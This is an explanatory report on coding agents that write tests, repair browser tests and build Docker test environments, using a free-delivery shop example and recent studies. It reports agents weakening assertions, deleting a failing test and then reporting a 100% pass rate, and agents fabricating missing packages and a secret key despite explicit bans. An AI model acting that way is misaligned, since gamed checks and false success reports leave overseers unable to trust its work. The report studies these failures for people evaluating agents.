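# Tests and infrastructure code written by AI agents, and whether an agent's own tests verify its work

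## What tests, oracles and coding agents are

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Programmers write many of these checks as code so that a machine can repeat them after every change. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, now write tests too, often in the same session as the program. They also write the files that set up the servers that the program and its tests run on.

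In a post of 24 April 2026, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, described Fireworks, a platform that runs AI agents' jobs safely, each in its own small virtual machine. Fireworks starts a virtual machine in 100 milliseconds and can move a running one between hosts. Language models wrote all of its code in four weeks. They also wrote its end-to-end tests, which test the whole running system as a user would. For each feature, an agent deployed the code to an isolated copy of the platform on a real cluster, ran the tests there, fixed what failed and deployed again until everything passed. The engineer who wrote the post calls these tests "the primary proof that things work."

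The team also had a separate agent review changes and used canary releases, which run each new version on a small part of the production system first. To verify something, the engineer submitted a job and checked the result, for instance whether the network rules blocked what they should. According to the post, reading the code was mostly unnecessary, and anyone who does read code should read the tests.

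The team used Rovo Dev, an agent that Atlassian sells. *How billing works for Rovo Dev* lists a price of $20 per user per month, and according to the *Rovo Dev* product page, the agent's features are now moving into Jira subscriptions. The post on Fireworks describes how the team worked, but it gives no count of faults that got past the tests, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeded.

### How a coding agent works

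A coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent sends the model a prompt. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to run, the agent executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call.

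A model's context is everything it can read at a given step: the conversation so far, the files it has opened, the output of its commands, and any standing instructions. The context window limits the size of the context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the earlier conversation, although notes the agent saved may carry over.

Running tests is an ordinary step in the loop. In the "like" button example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something "it believes works". The model itself judges when the task is complete, and passing tests are much of its evidence. In this report, the builder is the agent that writes the program, and self-written tests are the tests it writes for its own code.

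### The kinds of test

*Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, gives an example of a very simple test. The test uses a calculator to subtract 5 from 2 and compares the answer with −3, the expected result, which the programmer typed in. The line that makes the comparison is the assertion. *Best Practices*, part of the manual for the website-testing tool Playwright, also defines an assertion as a check that the expected and actual results match.

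Bender's example is a unit test, because it calls one function or component directly. An end-to-end test of the same calculator would open the application, press the keys and read the display. A regression test is any test that engineers keep and rerun after later changes to check whether something that used to work has broken. Some tools produce regression tests by running the program and recording whatever it returns. Such tests detect later changes in behavior, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out, but they cannot reveal a fault that was already present when the tool recorded the results.

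Most teams have a server rerun their tests. GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains this practice, known as continuous integration (CI). Whenever a programmer submits a change, the server builds the program, runs its tests and shows the results in the pull request, the page where colleagues discuss the change. The servers themselves may be set up through infrastructure as code, which means describing servers, networks and permissions in files that a tool uses to create them. Administrators once did this by clicking through a graphical interface. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* introduces one such tool.

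Engineers disagree about how much to rely on end-to-end tests. Bender recommends a mix of roughly 80% unit tests, 15% tests of a few components together and only 5% end-to-end tests. Large tests are slow, unreliable and hard to debug, and Bender does not want teams to treat them as a primary method for catching bugs. Atlassian's team did nearly the reverse. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) provides some evidence for the team's approach. Monperrus had an agent write a small operating system together with the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. The transcript records 113 defects in the system, of which 45 produced no error message. One was in an assembler feature that none of the agent's assembler tests used. The boot loader did use it, so the fault appeared only when a test started the whole machine, which got no further than its first 512 bytes of code. Monperrus concludes that unit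 tests cover what their author thought of, and here the author was the agent that had written the bug. But the agent also wrote the whole-machine tests, which caught 18 of the defects, so an agent's own tests can find real faults.

### The oracle problem

A test's oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. In the calculator test, the oracle is the number −3. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. It is the standard survey of the subject from before language models. After decades of work, researchers have become good at generating test inputs automatically, but their tools don't supply the correct outputs for those inputs. This is the oracle problem. When no specification or other reference gives the correct output, it has to come from a person who knows what the program is for.

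*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run it on 1900, but to judge whether "false" is the correct output, a tester must know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, whereas the rules for a shop or payroll program may be written only in a requirements document or known only to whoever ordered the software.

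*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines the oracle narrowly, as the expected result of a given test on a given version of the program, and notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's or from a user's. In practice, it lets the author of the pull request, "the person (or machine)", decide whether a test result is acceptable. Under this convention, an agent that writes a pull request also judges its own work.

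### The free-delivery example

Suppose an online shop has this requirement: orders of $50 or more ship free. Smaller orders pay $5. An agent reads the requirement and writes a function in the programming language Python:

```python
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be "at least 50", which Python writes as `>=`. The agent wrote "more than 50". The function is nevertheless right for almost every order:

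| Order total | Fee under the requirement | Fee the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| $49 | $5 | $5 |
| $50 | $0 | $5 |
| $51 | $0 | $0 |

Tests with orders of $20 and $80 would pass whether the function was right or wrong. The 2026 survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* argues that a test suite should distinguish between plausible but incompatible readings of a requirement. In the shop example, only a test with an order of exactly $50 can distinguish between the two readings.

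The agent does test that order. Its context still holds the function it has just written and perhaps its own note that delivery is free above $50. Like a careful tester, it goes to the boundary and writes down the fee it expects there:

```python
def test_fifty_dollar_order_pays_for_delivery():
    assert delivery_fee(50) == 5
```

The test passes, but a customer who spends exactly $50 pays $5 that the shop had promised to waive. The test can also cause problems after the session ends, because CI now runs it on every change. If a colleague later corrects `>` to `>=`, the test fails and CI reports the correction as a fault.

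A browser test looks like a more serious check. Playwright's *Writing tests* describes its tests as code that performs actions and then compares the state of the page with expectations. In that style, and in the language TypeScript, the same mistake looks like this:

```ts
test('a $50 order pays for delivery', async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto('/products/fifty-dollar-lamp');
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Add to basket' }).click();
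  await page.getByRole('link', { name: 'Checkout' }).click();
  await expect(page.getByRole('status')).toHaveText('Delivery: $5.00');
});
```

The script opens the page of a $50 lamp, puts the lamp in the basket, goes to the checkout and compares the delivery line with the text "Delivery: $5.00". Far more of the shop has to work for this test to pass, so it would fail if the button did not work, the server did not respond or the checkout page left out the fee. Although it runs more of the system, it is no better than the unit test at checking the threshold, because the expected text came from the same misreading.

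Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function *D* that accepts or rejects a piece of observed behaviour *a*. *D* may be partial, meaning that it need not give a verdict on every behaviour. They compare it with the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), meaning that it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour. One wrong number makes the agent's oracle both unsound, because it accepts a $5 fee on a $50 order, which *G* rejects, and incomplete, because it rejects a fee of zero, which *G* accepts.

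Nothing in the line `assert delivery_fee(50) == 5` shows where the 5 came from. The agent may have misread the requirement, copied what its function returns, or fallen back on what online shops usually do. Mughal and Bilal make this the centre of their review of 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as an oracle. They sort the studies by source of authority, meaning whatever one would point to when defending a verdict. Applied to the shop, their seven sources look like this:

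| Source of authority | What would settle the fee on a $50 order | Studies with this as main source |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The sentence "orders of $50 or more ship free" | 35 |
| The present code or its existing tests | Whatever the checkout charges now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | What the model learned about shops in training | 17 |
| A person's criteria | The shop owner's answer when asked | 7 |
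| A separate implementation | The fee a second checkout program computes | 5 |
| An earlier version | The fee the previous release charged | 2 |
| Crashes and malformed output | Nothing, as long as the page loads | 0 |

An oracle that treats the current code as correct will necessarily accept the shop's mistake. A written specification is a better authority, but somebody still has to read it correctly, and the agent had the right sentence available all along. Mughal and Bilal's ranking of sources is a conceptual claim about what can justify a verdict, not a measurement of error rates, and they grant that a defective specification can be worth less than a well-tested program.

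Agents do make mistakes of this kind. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an August 2026 article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an experiment in which agents wrote several small programs and their tests, in some runs writing each test before the code it covers. One task was to write a program that turns raw records into a financial report. In one solution, the agent added a headcount to a total in dollars and wrote a test that treated the resulting total as correct. The solution's 34 tests executed 99% of its code. Another model compared the solutions and noted a similar mix-up of headcount and dollars in three more of them. The experiment was tiny, as its author stresses, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

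Monperrus found a similar problem in the agent's assembler. It mistranslated a multiplication, so programs computed positions in arrays wrongly. Code that wrote an array and code that read it back used the same wrong formula, so the errors cancelled out and went unnoticed. The fault surfaced when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had filled in. According to Monperrus, the earlier checks had shown only that the code was consistent with itself.

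Testing one's own work can still help, as it did for programmers long before there were agents. Bender recounts how Google's web server team, which at one point in 2005 had to roll back more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users, began requiring tests with every change. Within a year, the number of emergency releases had halved. But at Google at least one other engineer reviews each change, and Bender wants a person to read the tests too, because "there are no tests for the tests themselves". Atlassian's team let changes reach its internal environment without waiting for such a review, saying it did not have the hours. Without that review, the value of an author's own tests depends on whether they are independent of the code, roughly whether a test can be right where the code is wrong.

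## How agents write and repair browser tests

In Atlassian's loop, agents wrote end-to-end tests, ran them and fixed whatever failed. Playwright supplies three agents for this kind of work. The planner explores a running website and writes a test plan, the generator turns the plan into test files, and the healer reruns failing tests and edits them. The agents arrived with version 1.56, whose files SourceForge (2025) lists under 6 October 2025. According to Playwright's documentation, each agent consists of written instructions and a set of tools, such as those for operating a browser. A developer installs the instructions with one command and runs them inside a coding agent such as Claude Code.

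### The planner

The planner needs a request, such as "Generate a plan for guest checkout", and a seed test, a short script that gets the site to a usable starting point, such as by logging in. A requirements document is optional. The planner runs the seed test and then clicks through the site. Its instruction file, *playwright test planner.agent*, directs it to work from snapshots, which are text outlines of the elements on a page, and to take screenshots only when necessary. It saves the plan as a Markdown text file so a person can read and correct it before any test exists. debbie.codes' *Playwright Agents Planner, Generator, and Healer in Action* demonstrates this on a movie-list site, where the developer asks for a plan and then has tests generated for one part of it.

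Without a requirements document, the planner has to base its expected results mostly on the site itself and what the model knows about similar sites. That is enough for many checks. In Playwright's example, a to-do list, the user adds one item and the expected result is that the counter shows "1 item left". It is not enough for the free-delivery rule, because using the site can't reveal whether the shop's owner wants a $50 order to ship free.

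Suppose the planner does receive the shop's requirement, while the site still charges $5 on an order of exactly $50. A plan in Playwright's format could then look like this. The notes in brackets are an addition, to mark where each expected value comes from:

```markdown
### 1. Delivery fee

**Seed:** `tests/seed.spec.ts`

#### 1.1 Order of exactly $50

**Steps:**
1. Open the page of the $50 lamp
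2. Click "Add to basket"
3. Click "Checkout"

**Expected Results:**
- The heading "Your order" appears (from the page)
- The delivery line reads "Delivery: $0.00" (from the requirement)
```

The wording and number format of the last line come from the page, where the planner can see them on a larger order, and only the amount comes from the requirement. A planner with no requirements document would see "Delivery: $5.00" at this point and could easily write that down as the expected result, in a plan that looked just as careful.

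### The generator

The generator carries out the plan in a live browser while it writes the test. As it goes, it checks that its assertions hold and that its locators work. A locator is the expression that finds an element on the page, such as "the button named Add to basket". For the plan above, the generator might produce this file:

```ts
// spec: specs/delivery.md
// seed: tests/seed.spec.ts
import { test, expect } from '@playwright/test';

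test('Order of exactly $50', async ({ page }) => {
  // 1. Open the page of the $50 lamp
  await page.goto('/products/fifty-dollar-lamp');
  // 2. Click "Add to basket"
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Add to basket' }).click();
  // 3. Click "Checkout"
  await page.getByRole('link', { name: 'Checkout' }).click();

  // Expected value from the page:
  await expect(page.getByRole('heading')).toHaveText('Your order');
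  // Expected value from the requirement:
  await expect(page.getByRole('status')).toHaveText('Delivery: $0.00');
});
```

In Playwright's example, the comments repeat the plan's steps and expected results, and the top two lines name the plan and the seed test. The comments about sources are again an addition to that example. Without them, a colleague opening the file couldn't tell that one of the two values rests on a decision by the shop's owner and the other on how the page happened to look that day.

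Checking against the live page works well for locators, since a locator that finds nothing is wrong. It is riskier for expected values. When the generator reaches the delivery line, the plan lists $0.00 but the page shows $5.00. If the generator keeps the planned value, the test correctly fails on its first run, but Playwright's documentation describes early failures as errors in the generated tests that the healer can fix. If the generator uses the displayed value, the test passes immediately but is fault-enforcing, meaning it will fail once someone corrects the delivery charge.

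### The healer, and the difference between repair and weakening

A failing browser test may mean that the test is out of date or that the site is broken. Repairing a test means changing it so that it runs again or matches a changed requirement, but can still fail on the wrong behaviour it was written to catch. Weakening a test means making it pass by letting some of that wrong behaviour through, and deleting the test is the extreme case.

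The healer runs the tests to see which fail. It reruns each failing test in a debugging mode that pauses at the error, then looks at the error message, a snapshot of the page, the browser's messages and the network traffic. It decides on a cause, edits the test and runs it again, repeating these steps until the test passes or the loop reaches a limit.

In a simple case, the fee is correct, but a designer has renamed the shop's "Add to basket" button to "Add to cart". The test stops at step 2 because no button has the old name. The healer repairs the test by finding "Add to cart" in the snapshot and changing the locator, then reruns it. This time the script reaches the checkout, where it still compares the delivery line with $0.00.

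Now suppose the button has its old name but the fee is wrong. Every locator works, and the error message shows that the test expected "Delivery: $0.00" and received "Delivery: $5.00". The healer can change the expected value to $5.00, which makes the test pass while customers still pay a fee that the shop had promised to waive. Playwright's documentation gives milder examples of changes the healer makes, such as to a locator, a waiting time or test data. The instruction file, *playwright test healer.agent*, also lists "Fixing assertions and expected values". It tells the agent not to ask the user questions and to "do the most reasonable thing possible to pass the test".

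The healer can instead skip the test. If the error persists and the healer is highly confident that the test is correct, the instructions have it mark the test with `test.fixme()`, so Playwright no longer runs it, and add a comment on what happens instead of the expected behaviour. debbie.codes' *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent* presents this as the answer to faults in the application. Skipping is much better than rewriting the value, because $0.00 stays in the file and the comment points to the fault. But a skipped test doesn't fail, so CI can report a successful run while the shop goes on charging $5, and the fault remains until somebody reads the list of skipped tests.

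To choose between the two, the healer has to know whether the test is right, and it can't tell that from the page. Suppose the owner has raised the threshold for free delivery to $60. A $50 order should now cost $5 to deliver, so changing $0.00 to $5.00 correctly repairs the test. The error message, snapshot and edit would be the same as in the faulty shop. The healer could find the answer in the plan, since the plan's name is in the test file and the healer has a search tool, but the workflow in its instructions has no step for consulting a plan or requirement.

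Updating an expected value is therefore a legitimate part of repairing a test. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026), a study of tests that stop working when the code they test changes, lists it among a model's typical repair actions. Another is inferring what the original test was meant to verify, so that the repair preserves it. In the shop example, the model would have to infer the delivery rule from a single line containing $0.00.

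### Why changing a locator is safer

Locators need frequent maintenance. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small trial of how well different methods find an element again after a page changes. Playwright scripts succeeded in 29 of 40 cases, while an agent that could search for the element afresh succeeded in 39. Some of the changes were artificial, but the trial shows why teams want help maintaining locators.

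A wrong locator also tends to make the test fail at a later step. If the healer had replaced the missing button with "Add to wish list", the basket would have been empty at the checkout and the test would have failed there. The assertions stayed the same, so a pass after the edit is evidence that the edit was right. *ReproBreak* (2026), a collection of broken locators from real test suites, relies on this. Its script puts the old locator back into the updated application's test and confirms that the test fails, then confirms that it passes with the new locator. The same script can check an agent's proposed repair.

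Assertions have no comparable safeguard. Once the healer has copied $5.00 from the page into the test, the rerun checks the page against its own earlier value and passes whether or not $5.00 is the right fee.

The distinction is not absolute, because an assertion also contains a locator. If the checkout page also showed the customer's previous order, with its own line "Delivery: $0.00", a healer could point the assertion at that line, and the test would pass whatever the delivery charge on the new order. Locators that select what the test compares therefore need a second look. A mistake in a locator used only to click something will usually show up later in the same test.

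*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) documents agents weakening tests. Five agents chose what to test in a large business application, wrote Playwright tests and repaired them. Lee analyzed 300 consecutive reports from 126 days of operation, covering ten groups of related tests. In seven groups, every remaining test eventually passed. In one of the seven, the agent had replaced `toBe(5)`, which accepts only the number 5, with `toBeTruthy()`, which accepts any number except zero. In another, after repeatedly failing to fix one of two tests, the agent deleted it on the seventh retry and reported a 100% pass rate. Counting these two groups as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%.

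Ten groups from one application are too few to show how often agents do this, and Lee classified the outcomes alone. But the mechanism is clear enough, because the repairing agent's only feedback was whether the test passed on the next run, and loosening an assertion makes the test pass as surely as a real repair does. In the shop, the equivalent would be a test that still checks that the delivery line is visible but no longer checks its text.

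Lee would let agents change locators but send any change in what an assertion means, or any drop in the number of tests, to a person. Software can flag both by comparing the files before and after. This conflicts with the healer's instruction not to ask questions, but a team can apply the rule when it reviews the pull request. A team could also keep some held-out scenarios where the repairing agent can't edit them. Lee also recommends stopping after six or seven retries. All the groups that succeeded did so within that limit, whereas the system kept trying through one stretch of 113 reports that contained no runnable test.

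### How many faults agents find on websites

So far the agent has had one rule and one test. Finding the faults in a whole site is harder, and an agent can miss a fault in two ways. It may never try an order of exactly $50, or it may try one, see the $5 fee and accept it as correct. Four experiments from 2026 help to separate these failures because they give the agent different amounts of information about what to check.

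Teoh and colleagues give their agent, WebTestPilot, the most information. It receives written requirements that set out the steps and the expected outcomes. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the instruction from which an AI website builder made the site, and the agent must write its own checklist and then work through it. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a project document that describes the site's features, and the agent then explores the site by writing Playwright code. The paper's collection of sites, CATTest, consists of 102 applications that Claude Code built, with the bugs it left in them. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a running site and a general request to look for defects, with no expected results.

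The table gives recall, the share of the known faults that the agent reported.

| Experiment | What the agent had besides the site | Faults | Model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebTestPilot, Teoh and colleagues | Requirements with steps and outcomes | 100 inserted in 4 applications | GPT-4.1 | 96% |
| WebTestBench, Kong and colleagues | The instruction for building the site | Left by the website builder in 100 applications | GPT-5.1 | 33.3% |
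| The same, with a checklist written by people | The instruction and the checklist | The same | GPT-5.1 | 63.4% |
| CATTest, Hong and colleagues | A project document | Left by a coding agent in 102 applications | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% |
| GUITAR-Bench, Wang and colleagues | Nothing | 95 inserted in 20 applications | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the sites, faults and models all differ. GPT-4.1, the oldest model in the table, has the highest score, which reflects its task more than the model. The CATTest figure is an average over applications, and an application without known bugs gets a full score if the agent reports nothing. The comparison within WebTestBench is the most informative because only the checklist changed.

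### Checks that agents do not think of

On WebTestBench, all ten models wrote checklists that covered 60% to 66% of the items on the human list. They covered 76% to 83% of the functions mentioned in the instruction for building the site, but only 40% to 54% of what Kong and colleagues call constraints, which are rules a site must obey even if nobody wrote them down. For example, a system for booking meeting rooms must not let two people reserve the same room for overlapping times.

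Giving GPT-5.1 the human checklist raised its recall from 33.3% to 63.4%, recovering about 30 of every 67 faults it had missed. Roughly half of its misses therefore came from not thinking of a check, and the rest from failing to carry one out or judge it. Agents get no credit for good checks that the annotators left out, so their own checklists may be somewhat better than their scores indicate.

GUITAR-Bench shows that agents also miss bugs when they search a running application for them. To build it, Wang and colleagues collected 3,595 fixes of real interface bugs, reduced them to 26 patterns and had a model insert similar bugs into working applications. They replayed each bug on a clean and a faulty copy to confirm that the symptom appeared, and people checked the results. The agents worked from screenshots and could take at most 300 actions per application. Recall, the share of inserted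 bugs found, ranged from 6.3% for the weakest model to 72.6% for Claude Code running Opus 5.5.

For every defect, Wang and colleagues recorded how far the agent got. Their percentages imply that the best agent reported 69 of the 95 defects and missed 26. For 5 of those it missed, it never reached the relevant part of the site. For another 11, it reached that part but didn't do what would have exposed the defect. For the other 10, it saw the symptoms but didn't recognize them as faults. In one of the applications, a "Create" button turned grey as soon as the user typed anything into the search box. An agent that visits the page sees both the box and the button, but it finds the bug only if it types into the box and then tries the button. None of the six models that Wang and colleagues ran in a simpler setup found any bug of this kind.

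Raising the limit from 300 actions to 500 increased the best agent's recall by only 3.2 percentage points.

### Results that agents misjudge

How well an agent recognizes a fault depends on more than the model. The simpler setup also used Opus 5.5, but ran it in a basic program without Claude Code's planning and memory, and recall fell from 72.6% to 42.1%. The agent reached and triggered somewhat fewer defects, but the largest change was in how many it noticed and reported. It saw the symptoms of about 25 defects without reporting them, compared with 10 in Claude Code.

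Some of the misjudgments were simple slips. One application converted numbers into Roman numerals but left off the final I in 421. An agent entered 421, received CDXX and noted that the converter "works normally". Others resembled the $5 fee more closely. In one application, a dialog for creating an item stayed open after use when it should have closed. The agent noticed, but took this as evidence of how the site was supposed to work and assumed that the designers wanted users to create several items in a row.

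Kong and colleagues observed a similar habit on WebTestBench, where models tended to pass an item when they saw no clear sign of a fault. The models also reported faults that didn't exist. Precision, the share of reported faults that were real, was below 35% for every model when it used its own checklist, partly because agents mistook slow-loading pages for broken ones. A builder that acted on every report would spend much of its time changing code that was already correct.

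Judging whether a site has bugs is also easier than identifying each one. On CATTest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly 99% of the faulty applications it judged, but its recall score for individual bugs was only 37.7 out of 100. Even the verdicts are less impressive than they look, because the published rates imply that 79 of the 102 applications had known bugs. A tester that rejected every application without examining it would be right 77% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model.

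Another comparison by Hong and colleagues shows that running the site does help. When Opus 4.7 drove the browser with Playwright, it scored 42.6 on recall and 38.3 on precision. When it only read the source code, its recall fell only to 35.9, but its precision fell to 10.6 because it reported many faults that never appeared in use. In the CATTest applications, agents also found a substantial number of bugs that human testers had missed.

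Once an agent has described a fault correctly, fixing it is comparatively easy. Wang and colleagues gave the best agent's 69 correct reports back to the same model, acting as the developer, and it fixed 67 of the faults. One of the two exceptions was a "Reserve" button that did nothing. The model made the button scroll down to the list of rooms, but in the original application it opened the checkout. Either design would be reasonable, and nothing in the report indicated which one the owner wanted.

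A written specification can settle such questions. WebTestPilot works from one, splitting each requirement into a condition, an action and an expected outcome. It extracts data from the page before and after the action in a fixed form, for example a cart as a list of products with prices and quantities, and writes assertions about the data. For the requirement that a product should be in the cart after a click, it also checks that the new subtotal equals the old one plus the product's price, although the requirement doesn't mention a subtotal.

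WebTestPilot's assertions follow a fixed form because models' free descriptions of a page are unreliable. Teoh and colleagues showed five models the same screenshot ten times each, asked whether the cart contained only one item, and got seven different answers. With these assertions, WebTestPilot reached 96% precision and 96% recall on the inserted bugs, compared with 26% and 69% for the best earlier agent. It also detected 22 of 23 bugs that the team had reproduced from real projects' public bug reports.

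In the free-delivery example, an inferred check on the arithmetic would miss the error, because a $50 lamp plus $5 for delivery does make $55. The $5 is wrong only because of the sentence about free delivery. Teoh and colleagues therefore assume that the requirements are complete, with every condition, action and outcome in order. Their results depend on this assumption. When they removed a tenth of the sentences at random, the share of tests that the agent could run to the end fell from 100% to 70%.

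## How agents build the environment the tests run in

A browser test that checks the delivery fee on a $50 order needs a machine with the shop's program, the packages the program uses, a web server and a database that lists a $50 lamp. If the test database listed the lamp at $51 instead, the faulty function would correctly return a fee of zero, and a test expecting "Delivery: $0.00" would pass. A test result therefore depends on both the program and its environment.

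Missing software can also distort the result. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test suite may silently skip tests when an optional package is absent. The run then shows no failures, even though the code those tests cover has not been tested.

Agents now do much of the work of setting up the environment that tests run in. They usually work in a container, an isolated space with its own files and installed software. A container starts from a saved copy called an image, which the program Docker builds from a text file of commands called a Dockerfile. Anyone can use the Dockerfile to recreate the same environment. An environment can also include cloud servers and networks, which teams often describe in Terraform files.

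### Repo2Run's loop

*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that produces a Dockerfile for running a Python project's tests. The agent starts in a container with Python 3.10. It reads the project's files, installs packages, tries the tests and uses any error messages to choose its next command.

A command that fails can still change the environment. For example, an installation that stops halfway may already have replaced some packages with other versions. So Repo2Run saves a snapshot of the container before each command that might change it. If the command returns an error, Repo2Run restores the snapshot, and the agent tries something else.

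Suppose the shop prints delivery labels with a package called `pycups`, which needs a system library that the container lacks. The agent's first attempt to install the package fails, and Repo2Run restores the container. The agent then installs the library and tries the package again, this time successfully. Once the tests are ready to run, a conventional program, not the language model, turns the surviving commands into a Dockerfile:

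```dockerfile
FROM python:3.10
COPY shop /shop
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y libcups2-dev
RUN pip install flask==3.1.0 pytest==8.3.4 pycups==2.0.4
```

The Dockerfile omits the failed attempt and gives each Python package a fixed version. Docker then builds the image from this file to confirm that it works from scratch.

Repo2Run produced Dockerfiles that built for all 420 projects in the experiment. When Hu and colleagues had the model write each Dockerfile from its own history instead, only 82 built. When they removed the snapshots instead, 407 built.

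Snapshots taken this way help only when a command reports failure, but an installation can succeed and still cause a conflict that appears several steps later. SetupX (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps a stack of snapshots, and its agent can return to any of them. It also searches a database of repairs that worked on other projects.

### Four meanings of "ready"

Setup tools use at least four different standards for a finished environment:

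| Standard | What happens | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | Docker completes every command in the Dockerfile | The file may leave out a package that the tests need |
| The tests are found | The test program loads the test files and lists the tests | The database may not be running |
| The tests run | The test program executes each test, whatever the result | A test may fail because of the environment or because of the program |
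| The tests pass | Every assertion holds | The environment may contain invented software or the wrong data |

Hu and colleagues count a project as successful if its tests can run, whether or not they pass. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that the software Hu's team released uses a weaker check, `pytest --collect-only`, which finds the tests without executing them.

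One reason not to require passes is that tests can fail in an environment that works properly. If the shop charges $5 on a $50 order, a correct test should fail, and an agent that had to make every test pass would be under pressure to hide the fault. But finding every test doesn't show that the environment works either. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examined the tests that failed in environments where the test program had found all of them. About 56% of the failures were of a type that mostly occurs when a service such as a database is not running, and another 22% were of a type that occurs when a setting is missing.

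SetupX tries to separate faults in the setup from faults in the project. During setup, a second agent that isn't allowed to install or change anything runs the tests and sorts the failures by cause. Afterwards, an agent called the Prosecutor looks for faults in the setup by trying the project's documented commands as well as its tests, and another called the Judge runs its own commands to confirm or dismiss each reported fault. A failing test counts against the setup only if the setup caused it.

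### How often agents succeed

Published success rates depend heavily on the standard the researchers applied. For EnvAgent, a group of cooperating agents that write and repair a Dockerfile, Cheng and colleagues counted images that build and run as successes. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) required more. It gave agents a project, a bug description and the correct fix, and they had to produce both an environment and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a bare virtual machine. A hidden check then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper.

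| Experiment | Standard for success | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run, Hu and colleagues | Tests can run | GPT-4o | 86.0% of 420 projects |
| EnvAgent, Cheng and colleagues | The image builds and runs | Four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | On average 43.5 of 54 projects |
| Codex and Claude Code, in the same experiment | The same | The same | On average 23.5 of 54 projects |
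| SetupX, Zhou and colleagues | The Judge upholds no charge | Qwen3.5-Plus | 92% of 100 projects |
| Claude Code, tested by Pan and colleagues | Tests are found | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.5% of 200 projects |
| Multi-Docker-Eval, Fu and colleagues | A new test fails before the fix and passes after it | Ten models from 2025 | 17.2% to 37.7% of 334 bugs and other issues |
| DeployBench, Wang and colleagues | An experiment from the paper runs | Five models, the best of them GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8% to 51.0% of 51 papers |

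None of these experiments measured the strongest models of late 2026, so current agents probably do better. Results also depend on the choice of projects. Pan and colleagues picked projects that an agent could not set up within ten steps, and Repo2Run reached 42.5% on those while SetupX reached 52.5%. EnvAgent's advantage comes partly from spending more time and money. With Claude Opus 4, it spent about 43 minutes and $10.50 on each project, while Claude Code stopped after less than a minute and a half and cost 58 cents.

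In Multi-Docker-Eval, the main obstacle was building the Docker image, which failed in about 36% of attempts. In another 13%, the agent submitted a test that passed even without the fix, so it could not have detected the bug.

Agents are also poor at judging when they have finished. In 102 of the 181 failures on DeployBench, the agent chose to stop, often after checking something easier than the task required. One task was to set up a method for training language models. An agent might confirm that the method's library loads, but the hidden check ran three training steps and looked for a file that only the method's central component writes.

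Some of Claude Code's failures in Pan and colleagues' experiment had a similar cause. It treated the work as complete once the tests could be found in the container it had been changing. In 22 of its 57 failures, its Dockerfile did not build. The researchers' own system, Graph2Env, repeats the whole setup in a fresh container before it finishes, and only one of its Dockerfiles failed to build.

### Invented dependencies

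A dependency is a package or service that a program needs. Sometimes the agent can't obtain one, for instance because a company keeps it on a private server. The agent should then report that the setup is impossible. Matter's November 2026 study examined how often agents instead write their own replacement, which Matter calls dependency fabrication.

Matter built four small projects, each requiring a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get. One package was on a server that only a company's own network can reach, and another required credentials that the agent did not have. Because no honest setup could make the tests pass, a pass proved that the agent had either invented the package or changed the tests, and Matter didn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done.

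In the first trials, agents in both Repo2Run and SetupX usually tried to install the package, failed, and then wrote a substitute with the same name. Both systems still marked most of these runs as successful, even though SetupX includes agents meant to find such faults. In a larger experiment with SetupX and the model Qwen3.5-Plus, agents fabricated the package in all 16 runs where the prompt didn't forbid it.

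An explicit ban had limited effect. When Matter added one to the prompt, 15 of 24 runs still broke it. When the ban was in the project's instructions for contributors, 21 of 24 runs broke it, and many agents never opened that file. The logs show that some agents had noticed the rule. One recalled it twice and checked whether it could reach the private server, then wrote the package anyway, explaining, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

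Matter also modified four real projects. In three, the missing part was publicly available, and SetupX's agent found the real one each time. In the fourth, Matter added a test that used a secret key to check a signature and left the key out of the project. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then made one up. It wrote a package that returned the invented key, and it changed the signature the test expected to match.

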